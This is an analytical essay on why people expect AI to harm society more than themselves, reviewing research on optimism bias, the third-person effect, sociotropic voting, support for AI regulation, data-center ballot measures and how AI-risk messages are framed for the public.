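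If exposure is uneven, a minority should also rate their own risk well above the average person's, as 20 of the 100 workers do in the example. In the Clearer Thinking survey, only 2.4% of Americans were more concerned about AI's effects on their own lives than on society. That seems too few, but a translator who expects to lose her job could reasonably be more concerned about a million others losing theirs. A better test would be to count how many people estimate a higher chance of harm for themselves than for the average person.

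### Do people think they are special?

Weinstein's 1980 study, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, found that students rated their chances as better than their classmates'. To learn which events produced the most optimism, he had a separate group of students rate how likely and how controllable each event was, whether they had experienced it, and whether they could picture the sort of person it happens to. The last rating reflects the idea that people compare themselves with a stereotype. Someone who pictures a heart attack victim as fat and sedentary feels safe because he goes running, and forgets that many of his classmates run too.

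Later research supports the idea that people's optimism about their own risk depends on whom they compare themselves with and how much control they think they have. According to *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism*, Perloff and Fetzer found in 1986 that college students rated their own risk below that of the average student, but about the same as that of their closest friend or a sibling. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* describes a survey of almost 8,700 people about COVID-19. Respondents were much more optimistic about avoiding infection, which they thought they could control, than about avoiding severe illness, which they thought they mostly couldn't (effect sizes of 0.80 and 0.35). Perceived control explained part of the difference.

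Some of the AI evidence fits this pattern. The musicians who thought AI less likely to replace them than other people in the same role may have pictured a typical victim, perhaps a session player who refuses to learn new software, or felt that they could stay ahead by working harder. Any one musician could be right to feel safer than their peers, but most of them could not be. The friend comparison also suggests that people see those they love as safer too, which may be why the Polish gap remained when the question asked about "you or those closest to you".

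The wording of a question about jobs may affect how much control people feel. Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students in Cardiff to compare their chances with those of other women in their year, on a scale from −5 (much less likely) to +5.

| Event | Average rating of own chances | How many women in 100 they expected it to happen to |
|---|---|---|
| Being fired from a job | −0.66 | 22 |
| Being out of work for six months | 0.04 | 37 |
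| Being forced to take an unattractive job | +0.32 | 50 |

The students thought they were less likely than others to be fired, no less likely to be out of work for six months, and slightly more likely to end up in a job they disliked. If workers think about AI in the same way, asking whether AI will "replace" them should produce a wider gap than asking whether they will struggle to find work.

A sense of control would explain the order of the three events, because a good employee can hope not to be fired but can't do much about a recession. But the order also matches how common the students thought each event was, and rare events can make people look optimistic when they aren't.

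### How optimism can appear without any optimists

In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that unbiased people can produce the results that psychologists had taken for optimism. Their paper has the same main title as Weinstein's, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*. Harris and colleagues illustrate the argument with imaginary people who know their own future. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. A researcher asks 100 of these imaginary people, six of whom will get it, to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3. The six choose +3. The other 94 know that their risk is zero, which is a little below the average of 6%, so they choose −1. The average answer is −0.76, which looks like optimism although everyone has told the truth. To bring the average to zero, each of the six would have to answer almost +16, but the scale stops at +3.

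Sampling adds to the problem because, when only a few people in a population will suffer a harm, random samples contain too few of them more often than too many. If the sample happened to include five future cancer patients instead of six, the average would fall to −0.80.

Both problems arise whenever people know something that distinguishes their own risk from the average, such as a family history of disease, even if they don't know the future.

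The remaining part of the argument, base rate regression, matters most for AI because it also affects surveys that ask for separate estimates. People tend to overestimate rare events, since a guess about a small percentage has more room to be too high than too low. Suppose 5 in 100 workers will lose their jobs to AI, but everyone thinks the figure is 15. Each worker also knows something about their own job, such as whether their employer has stopped hiring. 80% of the workers who will lose their jobs see this warning sign, as do 20% of those who will keep them. That is 4 of the 5 workers who will lose their jobs and 19 of the 95 who will keep them, or 23 in total.

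Starting from 15%, a worker who sees the warning sign should raise her estimate to 41%, and one who doesn't should lower it to 4%. These estimates average 13%, two points below the 15% that everyone gives for the average worker, because the workers see fewer than the 29 warning signs that a true risk of 15% would have produced. They therefore look optimistic about themselves even though they overestimate both their own risk and everyone else's.

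Two points is about the size of the Polish gap between respondents and the average citizen. A gap that small can therefore arise without wishful thinking, although the calculation doesn't prove that the Polish gap did. It doesn't explain why Poles also placed the average person in the world above the average Pole, since they had no private clues about either.

Good events can help distinguish wishful thinking from a statistical artefact. Optimists should think they are more likely than others to experience good events, even rare ones. Unbiased people will seem pessimistic about rare good events on a comparison scale, because most of them won't experience any. The Cardiff students rated themselves less likely than their peers to get a starting salary above £40,000 or win national recognition in their profession. Harris and colleagues found that the students' estimates of how common the events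 were accounted for 58% of the variation between events, and that how much the students wanted them to happen explained nothing further on its own.

Kruger's *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)* reports a similar pattern but explains it by psychology instead of statistics. When people compare themselves with the average person, they focus on their own chances and neglect the other person's. A worker thinks "AI probably won't take my job" and answers that she is safer than average, forgetting that it probably won't take the average worker's job either. This error doesn't come from wanting good news, and for common harms it makes people think they are more at risk than average. If almost everyone gets AI-generated scam calls, people would be expected to think they get more of them than others do.

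*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), co-written by Weinstein, replies to the critique. It distinguishes several types of optimism and argues that the criticisms mainly concern one of them, which researchers infer from a group's average when its members compare themselves with others. By contrast, a heavy smoker who puts his own chance of lung cancer at 1% is too optimistic by any medical standard, and the choice of rating scale can't account for his error. The paper also argues that the problems are less serious than they seem even for group comparisons. Harris and colleagues accepted that the criticisms are limited mainly to group comparisons, but noted that most of the research is of this kind.

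Harris and colleagues then looked for optimism in games of chance, where everyone's risk was the same. In one version, passers-by at a London university received £5 and would lose it if any of their four draws from a bag of six counters was red. Others estimated the chance that another player would lose. People who stood to lose the money didn't give a lower estimate than the others, and in a repeat they gave a higher one. Across all five studies, they found no sign of optimism once they had dealt with the statistical problems.

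These results are evidence against the idea that people always overestimate their chances of a good outcome. But people who judge the odds accurately for a bag of coloured counters may still deceive themselves about their careers, where they have to decide which facts matter. A musician judging her own risk can dwell on her loyal audience and ignore her falling fees. A bag of counters gives people little opportunity to select facts in this way.

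The problem with the −3 to +3 scale hardly affects the AI surveys, because most of them ask about oneself and others separately. It is more likely to affect the older studies, since Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe the single comparison scale as the method that optimism researchers had used most often. Polls with broad answer categories, such as the matched pair from Gottfried and colleagues, have a related problem, because most people can correctly expect a harm for society but not for themselves. The sampling problem matters most for small studies like the survey of 115 musicians, where the worst affected may already have left the profession.

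### News about the country, news about oneself

In *Mass media and judgments of risk* (1984), Tyler and Cook proposed the impersonal impact hypothesis to explain why studies disagreed about whether media reports change people's sense of danger. In its strict version, media reports change people's judgements of the risk to society but not of the risk to themselves, so whether a study found an effect would depend on which judgement it measured.

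AI seems an ideal case for the hypothesis, since most people hear about job losses from the news long before they lose a job. If the strict version were true, the recent surge in coverage would have raised only people's fears for others. But in the Quinnipiac polls, the share of workers concerned about their own jobs grew proportionally faster than the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities. Some of this personal concern may come from experience with AI, which more people now use. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026.

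The jump in worry that Gallup found among graduates in 2023 also fits poorly with the strict version of the hypothesis, because the same news was available to workers without a degree, whose views hardly changed. A weaker version, in which news changes societal judgements more readily than personal ones, remains plausible.

It can be reasonable to raise an estimate of the general risk after reading the news but leave the estimate of one's own risk unchanged. A forecast that AI will eliminate five million jobs is informative about the country but nearly useless to a dentist judging her own risk. But if the forecast convinces everyone that the average worker's risk has risen from 5% to 10%, and the dentist leaves her own estimate unchanged, some other workers, such as copywriters, must raise theirs by more than five points for the average to rise by five. If no workers raise their own estimates,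 they all accept that the average risk has risen, but none of them applies the increase to their own job.

### Does AI feel too far away?

EP Groningen, a group of environmental psychologists, describes psychological distance as a mental separation between oneself and other people, events or times. If this distance causes the gap, the gap should be wider among people who think AI's effects are far off than among people who think those effects are already here.

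The Polish ratings rose steadily from the respondent's own circle to the average person in the world, as this theory would predict. But saying that respondents expect more harm to people who seem distant to them comes close to restating the gap. To show that distance explains the gap, researchers have to measure distance separately. For example, they could ask when people expect AI to change their lives and check whether those who give later dates have wider gaps.

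Most Americans don't seem to regard AI as remote. Rainie and Anderson found that 18% thought it already had a heavy influence on their daily routine and another 45% expected this within five years, while 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. Yet surveys from around the same time still found that Americans expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves. The students' gap over lost academic skills was no smaller for the present than for the long term, which also counts against distance in time as the cause of the gap.

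Climate researchers have argued about this for longer. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence and found that most people think climate change is happening now and close by. The psychologist Ben Newell explains in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) that the review covered 27 opinion polls from around the world. As early as 1997, almost half of Americans thought climate change was already occurring. People who saw it as more distant didn't reliably do less about it, and experiments that tried to make it feel closer had little effect on action. These findings count against an assumption campaigners have often made, that people do little about climate change because it feels remote.

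The self-other gap still appears in the review. Americans expect more harm to the country than to themselves, even though nearly half think the country is suffering harm now. This shows that people can feel a danger is near without expecting to be its victims, so distance in time and place is a poor explanation for the gap. This objection applies less to social distance, the feeling that the victims are a different sort of person.

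Newell also doubts that psychological distance helps much to explain why people's feelings change when they do. The share of Australians who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, almost certainly because of the catastrophic bushfires of 2019–20. He thinks that calling this a reduction in psychological distance adds nothing to the explanation. The same caution applies to AI, where losing two clients would be enough to explain why a translator starts to worry.

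Using AI doesn't consistently make people more likely to expect it to affect them personally, either. In the 2022 Finnish survey, Oppenlaender and colleagues found that people who had tried an image generator thought the technology less important for their professional future than those who hadn't. But the tools were crude then, and the finding rests on a dozen people. Makridis found the reverse in Gallup's much larger and more recent surveys, where frequent AI users were the most likely to expect to lose their jobs.

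Others think the distance is emotional. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people and presented them with scenarios such as a cyberattack that disrupts daily life. They concluded that emotional distance helps to explain why people passively accept AI's risks. The study is weak evidence for this because it had no control group and the researchers had set out to look for denial. Many participants also felt powerless and thought AI's rise was inevitable, and someone who feels powerless doesn't necessarily feel safe.

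### Are other people easier to fool?

People tend to think that others are more easily swayed than they are themselves. This tendency, called the third-person effect, could also explain the gap for AI harms that work by deceiving or influencing people. W. Phillips Davison named the effect in 1983, after four informal surveys in which about 30 participants each estimated how much things like campaign messages and early election results would sway themselves and others.

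Deepfakes produce a large gap of this kind. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *Support for deepfake regulation*, surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023. On average, respondents rated the influence of deepfakes at 3.5 for their own opinions and 4.7 for those of the Swiss population, an effect size of 0.77. Since the respondents were a sample of that population, the two averages can't both be right unless people who join online survey panels are unusually hard to fool. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because deepfakes influence "the population" if they sway anyone in it.

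People take some account of their real exposure. Women rated the personal risks of deepfakes, such as loss of privacy, higher than men did (4.2 against 3.9), but the sexes didn't differ in how they rated the risks to politics, journalism or the economy. Deepfake pornography mostly targets women, so we would expect this difference if people were judging their own situation.

The best evidence that people are wrong about themselves comes from a test of skill. In three studies in the United States and Singapore, published in 2023, Ahmed found that people thought deepfakes influenced others more than themselves and thought they were better than others at spotting deepfakes. In the third study, participants had to tell real videos from fake ones. If the gap reflected skill, people with wider gaps should have done better, but the size of the gap didn't predict how well they did. People with higher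 cognitive ability had wider gaps, so intelligence doesn't seem to protect against this error and may encourage it.

People can be fooled by a deepfake without changing their opinions. Someone with firm political views might believe a fake video of a senator and still vote as before. So Ahmed's test shows that people overrate their ability to spot deepfakes, but only suggests that they underrate how much deepfakes influence them.

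The gap may come less from vanity than from people seeing more of others' mistakes than their own. Someone who falls for a deepfake usually doesn't find out, but does notice when a relative shares one. This would produce a gap even among modest people, and learning about their own mistakes should shrink it.

People's views on how AI affects thinking show a similar contrast. Rainie and Anderson surveyed 1,505 US adults for Elon University in May 2026, 1,163 of whom used large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

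| What all adults expect of others | What users report about themselves |
|---|---|
| 55% are not confident that people will keep their ability to think critically; 15% are confident | 42% say AI has improved their critical thinking; 8% say it has made it worse |
| 46% are not confident that people will keep their motivation and purpose; 15% are confident | 52% say AI has improved their motivation to learn new skills; 5% say it has reduced it |
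| 50% are not confident that most people will use AI appropriately and effectively; 15% are confident | 66% say they check AI's answers against other sources |

The two columns don't strictly conflict. Non-users answered only the questions about others. Those questions were about the future, while users described their own experience so far. People who feel that AI dulls their thinking may also have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users' answers more positive. Still, most American adults now use these tools every week, so a large share of the "people" in the left-hand column are also the users in the right-hand column. If the users are right about themselves, most of the harm people fear for others hasn't happened yet.

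Users who don't report a decline in their critical thinking may be wrong, because it is hard to notice a decline in one's own judgement. But many users do admit to problems with how they use AI. About half said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time when using it, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Only 8% reported that their critical thinking had got worse, so at least 31% of users think they are becoming too dependent on AI but don't say that it has harmed their thinking. Testing the same people's reasoning before and after a year of heavy use would show whether they are right.

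## Does expecting personal harm make people act or support regulation?

People can want AI regulated without expecting it to harm them. Nearly nine in ten American adults support safety standards for AI companies, while about half expect AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. Research on other policies suggests that political opinions depend at least as much on how people think the country is doing as on their own circumstances. Expecting personal harm probably matters more when people decide whether to protect themselves, for example by retraining.

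In SWPS University's report on its Polish survey, Muniak argues that people who see AI as a danger to others can easily put off preparing for it, for example by not learning to use AI tools well or not protecting their private data. He adds that the self-other gap may weaken support for education, retraining programmes and regulation, because the costs come now and the benefits seem to go to somebody else. These are plausible guesses, but the report doesn't test them. It analyses only how people rated the risk to themselves and others, not how they behaved or which policies they favoured.

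### Four kinds of response

Muniak's argument covers private preparation and support for policies, but people may decide about each differently. Researchers also study how high people rank AI as an issue and whether they take political action over it.

| Response | Example | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting a policy when asked | Telling a pollster that AI needs safety standards | Nothing |
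| Ranking AI as an important issue | Naming AI ahead of the cost of living | Nothing, but another issue has to rank lower |
| Political action | Signing a petition, or choosing a candidate because of AI | Some time, or a vote that could have gone to another cause |
| Private preparation | Retraining, or saving in case of job loss | Often a lot of time or money |

The retired nurse might tell a pollster that she wants strict rules for AI companies, then vote for whichever candidate promises to protect pensions, and do nothing to guard against scams.

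Some responses require a larger personal sacrifice, which is one reason to expect personal risk to influence them more. A $3,000 course makes sense for a bookkeeper mainly if her own job is at risk, but she gives up nothing by telling a pollster that she supports a rule that would help only strangers. Voting is similar. One vote almost never decides an election, so she gives up very little by voting for what she thinks is best for the country.

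### Voting on the state of the country

When the US economy does badly, congressional candidates from the president's party lose votes. *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior* (Kinder and Kiewiet, 1979) examined whether individual voters' own economic troubles explained this, using elections from 1956 to 1976. People who were unhappy with changes in their finances, or who had recently been affected by unemployment, showed little inclination to vote against the governing party. Votes depended more on how people thought business was doing nationally, and more still on which party they thought would manage the economy better. Political scientists call a political judgement *sociotropic* if it is based on how the country is doing rather than on one's own situation, a term from Kinder and Kiewiet's follow-up paper, *Sociotropic Politics* (1981).

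Mansfield and Mutz, in *Support for Free Trade* (2009), say this pattern occurs because people find it hard to connect their own lives with public policy. Someone who loses a job is unlikely to blame the government, but someone who hears that unemployment is rising may well do so, even if their own job is safe. Self-interest does affect opinions when a policy's effect on the individual is obvious. For example, smokers and non-smokers tend to disagree about smoking restrictions.

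Mansfield and Mutz also put both judgements into one statistical model, which is the comparison that AI research needs. They surveyed Americans by phone in 2004 and online in 2007, asking separately whether trade had helped or hurt the US economy and their family's finances. Both questions had the same five answers, from "hurt a lot" to "helped a lot". The table shows how much higher support for free trade was for each step up one scale, with the other answer and characteristics such as education, party and income held constant.

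| Survey | Respondents | One step better for the country | One step better for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, support measured on a five-point scale | 1,084 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| 2007, support measured on a four-point scale | 1,995 | +0.26 | +0.10 |

The judgement about the country was the stronger predictor both times, but only slightly in 2004. Mansfield and Mutz conclude that self-interest matters less than perceptions of the national economy, partly because people's wages and industry made no significant difference. People's beliefs about how trade affected their own family clearly did matter, but they could explain fewer of the differences between people because the most common answer was that trade had no effect on the family. The same may be true of AI, since 43% of voters in the Fox News poll thought it made no difference to their own lives.

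*Economies and Politics*, which uses a 1992 national election survey, argues that voters care about both their own finances and the country's, contrary to the view that they mostly ignore their own circumstances.

It is also hard to tell whether judgements about the country shape political opinions or the reverse. Someone who already dislikes the president may say the economy is suffering. In *Retrospective Economic Judgments Predict Individual-Level Changes in Vote Preference in the US*, Bai and Federico followed the same people over time in two studies. People's views of the national economy predicted later changes in their vote choices, but there were signs that their political preferences changed their views of the economy too.

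People who judge by how the country is doing may still be self-interested, as Kinder and Kiewiet warned in a passage that *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2021) quotes. For example, a bookkeeper who hears that AI is eliminating office jobs across the country may support regulation because she takes the news as a sign of what will happen to her.

### Smoking, nuclear power and computers

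Findings on risk are more mixed than findings on the economy. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) reviews what makes people want society to reduce a risk. He reports that demand for reducing lifestyle risks, such as smoking, depends mostly on the risk people see for others, while demand for reducing technological and environmental risks depends more on the risk they see for themselves. He doesn't say how strong either relationship is, so his results can't be compared with the trade figures.

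Sjöberg links the difference to control. People think they can control whether smoking harms them but doubt that others will manage it, so they see much more risk for others. Few people feel able to protect themselves from a nuclear accident, and they rate the risk to themselves and to others about equally. When two ratings are nearly equal, they predict people's policy views about equally well. A slightly better prediction from personal risk is therefore weak evidence that people support nuclear regulation to protect themselves.

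In 1999, Sjöberg and his colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swedes, 65.7% of whom responded. To Sjöberg's surprise, they thought that the risks of information technology, like those of smoking, mainly threatened other people. He inferred that they would demand less protection from these risks than from nuclear power or genetic engineering, because they saw little danger to themselves. This inference fits badly with his own account of smoking, in which people want action because of the danger to others.

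AI probably poses both kinds of risk. Many people think they can spot a deepfake or avoid depending on a chatbot, but few think they could stop an employer from automating their job or prevent human extinction. If Sjöberg's pattern holds for AI, support for rules on deepfakes should depend mostly on the harm people expect for others, and support for slowing AI down should depend more on the harm they expect for themselves.

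Sjöberg also argues that once a harm seems possible, its severity matters more than its probability. In his earlier studies, *Consequences of perceived risk*, people rated some trivial risks as high as deadly ones. They might rate the risk of catching a cold as high as the risk of getting AIDS, for example, but presumably few would want the government to treat the two as equally urgent. His argument helps explain how someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely can still want strict rules.

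### What studies of AI regulation have measured

To find out whether support for AI regulation depends on expecting harm to society or to oneself, researchers have to measure both expectations and compare people who differ in only one. Suppose that out of 100 people, 35 expect AI to harm both society and themselves, 25 expect it to harm only society, and 40 expect neither. Suppose 90% of those who expect harm to society support regulation, compared with 50% of the rest, and expecting personal harm makes no further difference. Support would still be 90% among the 35 who expect personal harm and about 65% among everyone else. A pollster who asked only about personal harm would find a difference of about 25 points and might wrongly conclude that people support regulation because they fear for themselves.

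Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a strong link between perceived risk and support for regulation, but they didn't separate expecting personal harm from believing the risk is real. They used the 2023 AIMS supplement, in which 1,099 Americans rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 4.4 for harm "to me personally", 4.9 for harm to people in the USA, 5.1 for harm to future generations and 3.9 for AI being likely to cause human extinction. They averaged the four ratings into one index. A score 1.6 points higher on this index went with about 0.8 points more support for slowing AI development and 1.0 point more for banning advanced AI, both also on seven-point scales. These differences were 0.49 and 0.59 standard deviations.

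These comparisons controlled for age, politics and other characteristics, as well as trust in the government, AI companies and AI itself. Each kind of trust had a much smaller effect than perceived risk. Adding the index raised the share of the variation in support that the model explained from 20% for one policy and 28% for the other to 46% for both.

Like the "perceived threat" index that Pauketat and colleagues used, this index mostly reflects perceived harm to society, but anyone could rerun the analysis with the four answers entered separately. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others (the average correlation works out to about 0.65), but a sample of 1,099 should be large enough to give at least a rough answer.

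Other recent studies have a similar limitation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with a question about whether AI is an opportunity or a risk "to human society", but has no matching question about respondents themselves. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses a nationally representative German survey from 2023. It found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate. So someone who expects AI to do great harm may still oppose new laws because she thinks the current ones are good enough.

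Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, because researchers change what people read and see whether their opinions change. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), however, reports three experiments in which information about automation convinced American workers that it threatens American jobs but didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Neither result separates fear for one's own job from fear for other people's.

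### How many people want regulation without expecting harm?

National polls can at least show whether people support regulation only when they expect to be harmed themselves. In September 2026, 91% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI (74% said very important), and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

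In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Even if every one of them supported the safety standards, the other 33 points of support would have to come from the remaining 47% of adults. At least 70% of those adults must therefore have supported the standards too. The same calculation gives a minimum for each question:

| Opinion | All adults | People who didn't expect more harm than good for themselves |
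|---|---|---|
| Guardrails are very or somewhat important | 91% | At least 81% |
| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards | 86% | At least 70% |
| AI companies should stop or slow down | 77% | At least 51% |

At least 20% of all adults both supported the standards and expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives.

Expecting personal harm could still make people more likely to support regulation, since the table gives only minimums. People who expect AI to help them on balance may also fear one serious harm, such as losing their job. Some support may have little to do with expecting harm, since 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a reason to want someone else to check their work.

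A September CBS News poll found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 30%, who chose a pause only until the systems' safety had been evaluated. People who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially likely to be concerned about job losses. But most Americans also thought the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China. So judgements about the country can make people wary of strict regulation as well as supportive of it.

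### How high does AI rank as an issue?

A policy that 86% of the public supports can still fail to be adopted if few people care much about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out that when the public ranks an issue low among the problems that matter, officials and organised interests mostly decide what happens. In June 2025, they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue, partly from message tests, that warnings about harms close to people's lives would mobilise people more than warnings about extinction.

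A year later, AI was still a low priority for American voters. Only 6% in Jain's poll put it among their two most important issues, and those who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined to do so. A comparable figure for people who expect serious harm to themselves would show whether they are more likely to prioritize AI than those who think extinction likely.

By contrast, more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections called AI data centers (the buildings full of computers that run AI systems) a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In an NBC News exit poll, 23% called them crucial and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

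But voters could call any number of issues a major factor. About nine in ten said the cost of living was one, and about as many said the same of government corruption. Asked to choose the single most important issue from a list, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to exit poll results from CBS News (2026). In a Wisconsin poll before the election, cited in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

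AI probably mattered more to American voters in November 2026 than in June 2025, when data centers were a much smaller political issue, but these polls can't show by how much. Respondents compared problems in the 2025 survey, whereas they rated each one separately in the exit polls' "major factor" questions. A voter who was angry about her electricity bill could call data centers crucial without having any view on AI. Press reports also differ on whether the NBC question was about data centers alone or "AI and data centers".

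### Voting against data centers

Many people could also vote on data centers directly. The Free Press Journal, citing a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC, reports 41 local measures in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio. They included outright bans, limits on energy use, and advisory votes. Voters sided against the industry on every measure except one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

This partly supports the view that people act when a harm is close to them. A data center can raise local power bills, and in the NBC poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. However, the measures were probably more common where people already objected to a planned project, so the results don't represent the whole country. The main harm was also to a community and came from a building. A translator who fears losing her work to AI and a neighbour who uses chatbots every day might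 both vote for a ban because neither wants to live beside a data center.

Views about society seem to have mattered as well. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Opposition to a local data center could also have come first and turned people against AI in general. An exit poll could compare personal and societal risk directly by asking voters about both.

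The results for candidates are even harder to interpret. Democrats who campaigned partly on pausing data center construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which their party had not held for decades. But early exit polls put President Trump's approval at 38%, and about three-quarters of voters were at least dissatisfied with the direction of the country, so Democrats would probably have done well whatever they said about data centers.

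### Preparing for AI oneself

The case that personal risk matters is strongest for private preparation, because the person who prepares also gets most of the benefit. Weinstein and colleagues also count beliefs about personal susceptibility among the influences on precautions. Muniak's worry about delayed preparation is therefore more convincing than his worry about regulation.

But the gap he found is too small to delay many people from preparing. Poles rated the risk to themselves and those close to them 2.4 points below the risk to the average citizen. If their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and everyone starts preparing once their own rating passes a certain level, raising every rating by 2.4 points would push at most about four people in a hundred past that level. A larger gap could matter more, as could a gap concentrated among people in the most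 exposed jobs.

Even if expecting harm strongly motivates people to prepare, the effect can be hard to detect because preparing makes them safer. For example, 100 translators might each put their chance of losing their work at 40%. Half of them then retrain as project managers and lower their estimate to 10%. A researcher who surveys all 100 afterwards will find that those who retrained are less worried than the rest, and may conclude that worry discourages preparation. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to ask about risk first and then follow the same people to see who retrains.

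The same problem makes it hard to interpret the link Makridis found between frequent AI use and fear of losing one's job. Some frequent users may have learned to use AI because they were afraid, which is the sort of preparation Muniak recommends.

People who fear harm may also not prepare for it if they don't know what would help. A translator who is certain that AI will take her work has good reason to retrain, but she may hesitate to spend two years training as an accountant if she thinks AI will take that job next.

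## Does making AI risk feel personal help public education and advocacy?

Making AI risk feel personal can help people who underestimate their own danger, but there is little evidence that it gets the public to act politically. When people compare messages about AI, they find those about jobs and children more compelling than warnings of extinction. But these messages also appeal to people who have no job to lose and no children, so they may work mainly because the harm they describe is concrete and already happening.

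### The case for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, make the fullest case for personal framing. They want governments to guard against catastrophes, including human extinction, but they think campaigners who open with extinction won't win public support. They give three psychological reasons.

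People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold on to their existing beliefs. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, may catch people's attention and then put them off the argument.

People also underestimate exponential growth. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year would predict only 22-fold growth over those three years. A forecast of superintelligence within a few years will sound absurd to that person, however carefully forecasters explain it.

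Finally, people engage more with information they can relate to themselves. Most people can imagine losing a job, and any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues think anti-nuclear campaigners had an advantage because in the 1980s many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

The arguments about death and about personal reference points are hard to reconcile. A warning can only remind people of their own death if they apply it to themselves, and the lack of reference points is supposed to stop them from doing that. Each argument could be true of different people, but then campaigners would have to calm some of their audience and make the danger more vivid for the rest. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond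 to messages about AI.

Their best example of a story that did move the public was also about a death. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide. The news was then widely covering the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. So people don't turn away from every message about death, though they may find it easier to think about someone else's death than their own.

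### How the message test worked

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, existential risk, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

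Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well and were the most consistent, while existential risk came last.

This method stops respondents from rating everything highly, but it only measures how messages compare with each other. Suppose one respondent would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages, and another wouldn't sign after reading any of them. Both have to choose a best and a worst message every time, so their scores could be identical. The test therefore can't show how many people a warning about extinction would persuade, or whether it would work better than saying nothing. It also didn't measure behaviour, since respondents weren't given a petition to sign.

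Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Respondents chose the other mental health messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. A different writer might also have produced a better or worse set of messages about extinction.

According to the paper's text, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract is therefore wrong to say that it did worst in every group, although the ranking for people aged 18 to 24 is uncertain because that group was presumably small.

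The paper's other two authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that presents the work in *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. All four therefore have a professional interest in how people campaign on AI or make policy about it. That is a reason to want an independent test, but the result doesn't obviously make them look good. Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

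### Concrete harms to other people

The people who responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children were 65 or older, particularly those with adult children. Most people that age have retired. Adults without children ranked messages about children second among the six themes. If the messages worked by making listeners fear for themselves, we would expect jobs to matter most to people of working age and children to matter most to parents of young children. A retired nurse may care about jobs because she worries about her son, or because mass unemployment would be bad for the country.

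Trippenbach and colleagues also used their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to look for groups that campaigners could easily mobilise, and they recommend two. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI eagerly and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. The "World Guardians", about 31 million people, feel their own jobs are less vulnerable but are almost twice as likely as others to worry about what AI will do to future generations. They vote, sign petitions and want more regulation.

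The larger of the two groups has roughly the nurse's combination of beliefs, and its members are still politically active. This can't show that worrying about others causes action, because the researchers chose both groups partly for their willingness to act. But it does show that millions of people can feel fairly safe themselves and still take part in politics.

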